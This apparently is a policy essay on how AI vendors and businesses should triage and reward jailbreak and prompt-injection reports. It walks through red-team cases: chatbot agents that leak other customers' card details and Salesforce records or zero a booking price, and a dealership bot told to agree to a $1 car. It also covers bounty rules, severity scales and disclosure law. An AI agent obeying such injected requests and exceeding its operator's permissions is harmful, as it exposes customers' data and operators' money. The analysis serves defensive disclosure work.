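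## Is a business a victim when a customer jailbreaks its chatbot?

Customers share a business's website chatbot more loosely than colleagues share an agent. They can't see one another's chats, but the chatbot may serve them all through one account that can open everyone's records. Three parties have a stake in what the chatbot does. The vendor supplies the model and often the platform for building on it, the operator is the business that builds the chatbot and offers it to others, and the customer types the prompts.

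A customer who tricks the chatbot in their own chat may look to the vendor like a self-jailbreaker, as Maria was when she typed her own instruction. But for the operator, that customer is an outsider instructing a program that holds the operator's credentials. Tymshare was in the operator's position when a user got its compiler to overwrite the billing records.

### A travel agent that gave away a trip

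Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that the researchers built so they could attack it. They used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for building agents. The agent took bookings for a fictional travel company, with no employee involved. Its records were in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and contained made-up names and card details.

The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions and three actions on the reservation records.

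| Action | Intended use | What the researchers made it do |
|---|---|---|
| Create item | Record a new booking | Nothing unusual |
| Get item | Show one reservation, found by its number | Show several reservations at once, with card details |
| Update item | Change details such as dates or the number of guests | Change a price from $1,000 to $0 |

The agent refused to list its actions at first, but it described all of them after the researchers presented the request as part of its own instructions.

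The researchers got the card details by asking for reservations 23 to 25, without any trick. The agent ran "get item" once for each number. The researchers had chosen that action over a similar one called "get items" because they expected it to return a single record. Even a strict limit of one record would not have protected anyone, because a customer could have asked for reservation 23 and then for 24. The agent needed a check that the reservation belonged to the person asking.

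Ordinary websites have the same flaw when they show visitors any record whose number they supply. Security engineers call it an insecure direct object reference, and Google lists it among its examples of serious cloud vulnerabilities. A triager who saw only a chatbot disobeying its instructions would miss the flaw. The case meets both of the test's conditions, and the victims are the other customers whose card details leaked.

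The free trip costs the travel company $1,000 but harms no other customer, so the victim condition holds only if the operator counts as "someone other than the prompter". The boundary condition holds either way. The agent's account could edit the price field, but travel companies don't let customers set their own prices, so a customer who talks the agent into changing the price has used its permissions to do something the customer wasn't allowed to do.

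The experiment shows that an attacker needs little skill once an operator has made these mistakes, and employees with no security training can make them in Copilot Studio. Because Tenable wrote both the agent and the attack, the experiment doesn't measure how many real businesses are exposed.

### An inbox open to strangers

The security company Zenity tested a more realistic agent. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had released a video about McKinsey's agent in October 2024. Every email to a customer-service inbox triggered the replica. Without needing anyone's approval, it looked up the customer in Salesforce, a database of customer records, found the right representative in a spreadsheet, and emailed that person a summary.

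The attackers first emailed the agent to ask for the names of its knowledge sources and then for a list of its tools, and it answered both requests. Using the source names, they emailed again to ask for the spreadsheet's contents, and the agent sent back the whole file. The file held only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs says the agent could leak about 100 at a time. Another email extracted dozens of full customer records from Salesforce.

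One of the four triage questions, whose session ran the instructions, has no good answer here because no victim was logged in. Zenity calls the attack an indirect prompt injection, but that label is doubtful because the sender wrote to the agent directly, as any customer would. The answers to the other three questions are still enough to count the attack as a vulnerability, because an outsider obtained records about other people without permission to read them.

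Zenity reported the attack on February 21, 2025. Microsoft released a fix on April 24, rated the flaw critical and paid $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest that it mainly added a filter to recognize malicious prompts. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity expects differently worded ones would get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an independent commentary, raises the same concern. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar attacks. Zenity sells protection for such agents, which is a reason for some caution about the number.

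A similar report could now earn more. Since December 2025, Microsoft has offered up to $30,000 for a critical prompt injection in the programme that includes Copilot Studio. For consumer Copilot, the maximum for that category has fallen from the $30,000 offered in 2024 for the planted email to $8,000 under Microsoft's October 2026 rules.

### Whose flaw is it?

Microsoft's payment to Zenity seems to conflict with its written rules. The December 2025 version of the programme for Copilot Studio excludes flaws based on "user-created apps" and security misconfiguration by a user or administrator. Read literally, the first exclusion would cover every Copilot Studio agent, since customers create them all. Zenity called its own demonstration agent misconfigured, because untrusted people could reach it and it had privileged permissions. Microsoft changed its exclusions twice in 2025 after Zenity's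 report, so the wording may have been different when Zenity submitted it. The more natural reading is that a report must identify a flaw in something Microsoft supplies, even if the researcher had to build an agent to demonstrate it.

The other two vendors draw a similar line. As of March 2025, Google did not authorize researchers to test its cloud customers' applications, though the customers could authorize it. Google Cloud makes customers responsible for access controls and for securing their own applications on its agent platform, while Google secures the platform and the infrastructure under it. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty does not exclude applications that customers build, but its examples of a victim's agent are OpenAI's own products. OpenAI invites reports of flaws in "our systems" through its security bounty. A shop's chatbot that merely calls an OpenAI model probably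 falls outside both bounties.

Under these rules, a researcher can tell who is responsible for each layer, but a single attack can pass through several. According to Microsoft's guidance, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, and a provider may offer some controls as settings for the customer. This suggests that triagers might ask whether a careful operator could have stopped the attack with the controls the platform provided.

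For Tenable's agent, the answer is almost certainly yes. Tenable advises splitting up data stores and limiting which fields an agent can edit, so the operator could have kept prices in a file that the agent could only read. The agent did not need access to the card numbers at all. The same design would have had the same flaws on another company's platform.

Zenity's agent is a harder case. Zenity recommends specifying which addresses can trigger an agent, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from unknown senders because some of them are new customers. Restricting outgoing mail to colleagues would have been better, since the agent didn't need to write to anyone else. The operator should have done this if Copilot Studio allowed it, and otherwise Microsoft was responsible for the missing control. Either way, Microsoft could filter malicious prompts for every operator at once, which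 no single operator could do.

Microsoft has since treated another such leak as a flaw in its platform. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text entered in a SharePoint form could trigger Copilot actions and send customer data to an attacker's email address. MITRE's CVE entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-21520*, lists Copilot Studio as the affected product and says the attacker did not need to log in. Salesforce patched a very similar flaw in its agent platform, where instructions typed into a public sales form made an agent send out records of potential customers by email. In both cases a business had done something ordinary by connecting a public form to an agent, and the vendor accepted that its software should have handled the text more safely.

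The answer also depends on what the vendor promises. Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio says guardrails "prevent agents from executing actions outside their defined scope", and an operator might reasonably rely on that. But the same document advises adding approval steps for financial transactions and role-based access controls, and Tenable's agent changed a price without anyone's approval. Tenable had also included updating reservations in the agent's scope. Microsoft would therefore have a good case for calling the free trip the operator's mistake.

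The free trip would still be a vulnerability, but the report would belong with the travel company. A researcher who finds such a flaw in a real business's agent may have nowhere to report it, since the vendor's bounty excludes the agent and the business may not have a bounty or even a security contact.

### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chris Bakke posted screenshots on X of a conversation with the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. Bakke had told it to agree with anything the customer said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. Bakke then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed.

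This case resembles Tenable's free trip, except that the chatbot only produced a sentence. It did not enter a one-dollar price in the dealership's sales records or release a car. Bakke didn't gain access to any data, action or function that the dealership had closed to customers, so the case doesn't meet the boundary condition.

The dealership did suffer some embarrassment, but embarrassment alone doesn't make a business a victim, just as it doesn't make a vendor one. The attacker also gains little, because anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot insulting its owner. The dealership should still want to hear about the problem, and its web team can handle it as a content issue.

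A chatbot's promise becomes more serious when another system or an employee acts on it. If the chatbot could issue a discount code that the checkout accepted, a customer who talked it into a 100% discount would have gained access to a function reserved for staff. The same applies if employees honour whatever the chatbot offers, because the operator has then made those offers work like discount codes. Whether a court would enforce the promise is a separate question, and a customer who told the chatbot to say "legally binding" would probably have a weak claim.

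| Finding | Who loses? | Victim condition | Boundary condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel agent reveals card details | Other customers | Holds | Holds |
| The travel agent sets a price to $0 | The operator | Holds if the operator counts | Holds |
| The service agent emails out customer records | The operator's customers | Holds | Holds |
| The dealership's chatbot promises a $1 car | The operator, through embarrassment | Does not hold if embarrassment is excluded | Does not hold |

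An operator therefore doesn't need to call itself a victim to judge these cases sensibly. Under the boundary condition, the free trip counts as a vulnerability and the one-dollar car doesn't, provided the operator defines the boundary by what the customer is allowed to do rather than by what the agent can do.

### What should an operator's own rules say?

If a business copied vendors' rules for its own bounty, several clauses would exclude attacks it most needs to know about.

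| Vendor's clause | What an operator would miss by copying it | Better wording for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft excludes injections with no security impact on users other than the attacker | The free trip, which affects no other user | Exclude injections that affect no other person and change none of our records, prices or orders |
| Google excludes jailbreaks in the reporter's own session | Possibly both of Tenable's findings, if a triager reads the clause literally | Exclude jailbreaks whose only result is text shown to the person who typed the prompt |
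| OpenAI accepts third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent | A customer's typed attack, because the agent belongs to the business | Accept any text that makes our agent exceed its author's permissions |
| OpenAI requires an injection to work at least half the time | A free trip that works one time in ten | Accept any success that our logs confirm |
| Microsoft excludes user-created applications | Every flaw in the business's own agent | Leave this clause out |

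The 50% rule is particularly unsuitable for financial attacks, because a customer can keep asking for a free trip until one attempt succeeds. The operator also needs a threshold less than an outside reviewer does, because its booking system would record the changed price.

The operator's rules also need to list what customers may do. The travel company's list might let customers view their own bookings and change the dates, but not see anyone else's booking or edit a price. Without such a list, a triager can rely only on the agent's instructions, which may be incomplete. Comparing the agent's three actions with the list would have revealed Tenable's mistakes before any attack, since two of the actions let customers do more than the list would have permitted.

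An operator should be stricter than most vendors about how people test. Asking a live travel agent chatbot for reservations 23 to 25 would expose three real customers' card details, so the business should provide dummy bookings and forbid researchers to guess other numbers. The business can authorize tests only of its own agent, so any test that reaches the vendor's systems has to follow the vendor's rules, as Microsoft explicitly states for its own systems.

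Researchers often can't tell which layer failed, because they see only the chat window. The operator has the agent's settings and logs, so it can more easily repeat the attack on a properly restricted copy. If the copy still leaks, the operator can send the vendor a report that the exclusion for user-created applications doesn't easily cover.

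## What if the people harmed do not use the product?

A jailbreak can harm people who do not use the product. Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot, gets it to write working ransomware and uses it on a hospital. A triager would call this a self-jailbreak, because the prompter wrote the instructions, ran them in their own session and accessed nobody else's account. But the jailbreak also helped the prompter harm other people, the hospital's patients, so the victim condition is met if read literally.

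This is a serious problem for the test, because some of the outputs it treats as content issues could hurt far more people than a leaked mailbox. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

### Whom do vendors mean by a victim?

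Vendors avoid the result of a literal reading by using "victim" in a narrower sense. Microsoft's exclusion refers to "users other than the attacker". Google's 2023 table refers to a victim's account, a victim's session and "victim users". OpenAI refers to a victim's agent, and its case-by-case clause requires a direct path to user harm.

Another of OpenAI's conditions is broader because it doesn't specify who must be harmed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a report to the safety bounty must show a design or implementation issue that an attacker can abuse to cause "material harm". An attack on a hospital would certainly cause material harm, but a jailbreak that enabled one would still be ineligible for the public programme because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks.

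Anthropic's public security policy of May 2026 excludes all issues with model content, including jailbreaks, so Anthropic doesn't need to define a victim for this purpose. The policy gives a separate email address for these issues.

In practice, the victim condition protects other users and account holders, and sometimes the company. Vendors could make their rules clearer by stating this, but they would still need a reason for leaving out everyone else.

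### Can vendors justify leaving out the public?

One possible reason is that a dangerous answer harms nobody until a person acts on it. The ransomware's author still has to get into the hospital's network, and many people who jailbreak a model never intend to use what they get. In a leak, however, the victim loses control of their data as soon as it reaches the attacker.

The need for a further act before anyone is harmed is a reason to rate some jailbreaks as less severe, but it doesn't show that they have no victim. The victim condition requires only that an attacker *can* harm someone. The API key that leaked from Slack AI would also have done little damage until someone used it. The further act is also the attacker's own, whereas in social engineering it is usually a mistake by the victim.

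Vendors can also reply that the information is available elsewhere. Google's 2023 criteria excluded harm that was already possible with other tools, and OpenAI excludes answers that are easy to find with a search engine. If a jailbroken model only repeats a page from a public textbook, the public is no worse off. But someone has to check that the particular answer is available elsewhere.

Anthropic had to make such a check in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model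 for everyone until July 1.

Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but other researchers with the details could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic's findings are right, this jailbreak gave attackers very little. Even so, the US government had treated a jailbreak as a security matter without any sign that another user had lost data.

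Comparing models with one another can also make a shared weakness look harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. If vendors could excuse an answer because their competitors' jailbroken models also give it, an answer that every model gives would not count against any vendor. A fairer baseline is what an attacker could get without jailbreaking any model.

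### Does the problem belong to safety teams?

A vendor may accept that the harm is real but say that its safety team should handle it. This is reasonable if the safety team receives the report and can act on it. Barton-Cooper, who researches AI safety at the non-profit MATS, and Gleave, who runs the AI testing organization FAR.AI, found that safety teams often don't receive the report or can't act on it.

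They tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot describe the jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

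That is one researcher's experience, but companies usually make firmer commitments to people who report security flaws. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and not to take legal action over research that follows its policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that jailbreak researchers may lack such legal protection, because probing for harmful answers breaks vendors' usage rules and their security programmes often exclude this work.

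Vendors also argue that jailbreaks are too hard to fix for a bounty to be useful. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023. The Fable 5 case is evidence against this. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

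The classifier did not remove the underlying weakness, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But Microsoft paid a bounty for Zenity's report on a customer-service agent, even though its fix seems to have been a similar filter. So an incomplete fix is a weak reason to treat the two kinds of report differently.

### How to rate a jailbreak without naming a victim

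After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and scores them on four factors:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
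- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A triager adds the scores to get a provisional level, which the vendor can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall.

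Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

The scale is based on new abilities rather than permissions, as is Google's 2023 exclusion of harm already possible with other tools. The scale therefore fits the ransomware case much better, but a triager has to know what attackers can already do, which is harder to look up than who may open a file.

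The discoverability score could create a bad incentive if a vendor also used the scale to set rewards. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on this factor, while one that is already public gets the maximum score, so a researcher could earn less by keeping quiet. The scoring does make sense for deciding how quickly to respond.

### What vendors pay for in private

Vendors already buy some of the jailbreaks that their public bounties exclude. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said that many bounty programmes excluded jailbreaks and that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". At the time, Anthropic was launching a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI announced another, for biology and chemistry, in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

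| Programme | Opened | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased safety system | August 2024 | A new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area, such as chemical or biological weapons | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
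| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later models | July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic's 2025 bounty was open only to invited researchers and ran until May 18. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants then moved to another invitation-only programme, which covered Claude Opus 4 and other safety systems Anthropic might develop.

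OpenAI's latest biology bounty began as a fixed-term contest. On July 9, OpenAI made it an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

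OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shows how a company can judge a jailbreak without looking for a victim. For the April round, OpenAI chose five questions in advance. The researcher had to start with a clean chat and get answers to all five with a single prompt, without triggering moderation. Triagers could apply this fixed standard instead of deciding from scratch how dangerous each submitted answer was.

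The requirement for a single prompt is harder to defend as a measure of danger. A universal prompt is worrying because anyone who obtains it can reuse it for many requests. But a researcher who used five prompts to answer the five questions would have extracted the same information and qualified for a partial reward at most. Anthropic argues that narrow jailbreaks are typically less severe because they limit what an attacker can do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a narrow jailbreak in a high-risk area can still be dangerous.

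OpenAI's $50,000 reward is nearly seven times the maximum of its public safety bounty and ten times what 0DIN pays for a highly rated jailbreak, but far below the top payout of OpenAI's security bounty. OpenAI clearly considers some self-jailbreaks important, even though it keeps them outside the test.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan is also offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

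### Would a clearinghouse be better?

Private bounties exclude researchers the company doesn't accept and restrict what the others may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule in Anthropic's private programme that forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Anthropic's public security policy is much more open. It supports researchers' right to publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and lets them report similar flaws to other companies.

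Some extra secrecy is reasonable for a prompt that reveals how to make a weapon, but it is harder to justify permanently barring a researcher from saying that the prompt existed and that the company fixed it. The secrecy can also leave other vendors exposed, because a universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models and the agreement may not clearly allow the researcher to warn them.

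Anthropic takes a more open approach to cyberattacks. Its programme for Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers tell other affected vendors, but it pays nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all leading developers to run year-round programmes for a wide range of harms and to publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected companies. If a developer graded its own reports, an independent expert would ideally hear appeals.

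In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would:

1. check who the reporter is and accept the jailbreak
2. grade it with a rubric that all the leading developers had helped to write
3. notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time
4. give developers a limited period to fix it, then help the reporter publish
5. pay the reporter from a fund that the developers finance.

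The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. The FLARE-AI project already offers a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to take part.

A clearinghouse would make it harder for a company to bury a report or understate its severity. It would also hold working prompts for extracting weapons information in one place, which would make it a target for attackers. Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing most software flaws, because a fix that blocks one wording may leave a close variant working. Attackers could use a biology rubric detailed enough for expert grading to learn which answers are most useful. The proposal addresses some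 of these risks by keeping prompts and outputs secret, but the biology rubric would need more care than the cyber one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave somewhat overstate the lack of reporting channels when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, and the company's May 2026 policy gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. Their complaint is stronger if "safely" includes legal protection and some assurance that the company will respond.

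### British advice on safeguard bypasses

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre also consider how far ordinary disclosure practices suit jailbreaks. They use the term "safeguard bypass", which describes what the attacker got past. The term therefore covers the ransomware case without any argument about who counts as a victim.

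The two bodies broadly welcomed efforts to have outsiders find and help fix bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They discussed both bounty and disclosure programmes, starting from the security centre's existing toolkit for reporting vulnerabilities.

They also warn developers not to begin with a jailbreak bounty. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they advise companies to establish mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures first, because a company without them might mishandle reported bypasses. This advice is especially sensible for smaller vendors. Piao and colleagues found that many AI companies have no reporting channel, and a company that can't receive reports of ordinary security problems, such as a leaked password, is unlikely to respond well to a report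 of a jailbreak that reveals how to make a nerve agent.

### Does EU law count harm to the public?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets rules for how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities in "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software products on the EU market. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in such a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat".

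An earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines a "cyber threat" as any potential circumstance, event or action that could adversely affect network and information systems, their users "and other persons". Hospital patients are other persons, so on its face the definition is wider than the vendors' idea of a victim.

The ransomware case fits the definition fairly well, because the attack harms patients by disrupting the hospital's computers. The model's failure to refuse could count as a weakness in the product, since the manufacturer designed it to refuse. The nerve agent case is much less certain. Its victims are also other persons, but the attack need not affect any computer system, and few people would call it a cyber threat. A court might read "and" strictly and require some effect on systems or their users as well. The definition may therefore be least useful for biological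 and chemical weapons, the harms for which OpenAI and Anthropic have offered private bounties.

Many AI services also fall partly or wholly outside the Act because they run on the vendor's servers. The *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) counts "remote data processing" as part of a product only if the manufacturer developed the processing software or is responsible for its development, and if the product cannot perform one of its functions without the processing. The final Act kept both requirements.

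The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. If the same company sells a desktop app that relies on the same model, the model's servers may count as part of the app. The Act could then cover a jailbreak typed into the app but not the same jailbreak typed into a browser. A shop's app that calls another company's model is a different case, because the shop didn't develop the model or have it developed.

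Even where the Act applies, it doesn't require companies to pay for jailbreaks. It matters mainly for how they handle and report flaws. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) highlights the Act's new requirements for vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Under the Act as adopted, reporting duties apply from September 2026 and most other duties from December 2027. If regulators counted jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, vendors might have to report popular ones repeatedly, which gives regulators a practical reason to prefer a narrower reading.
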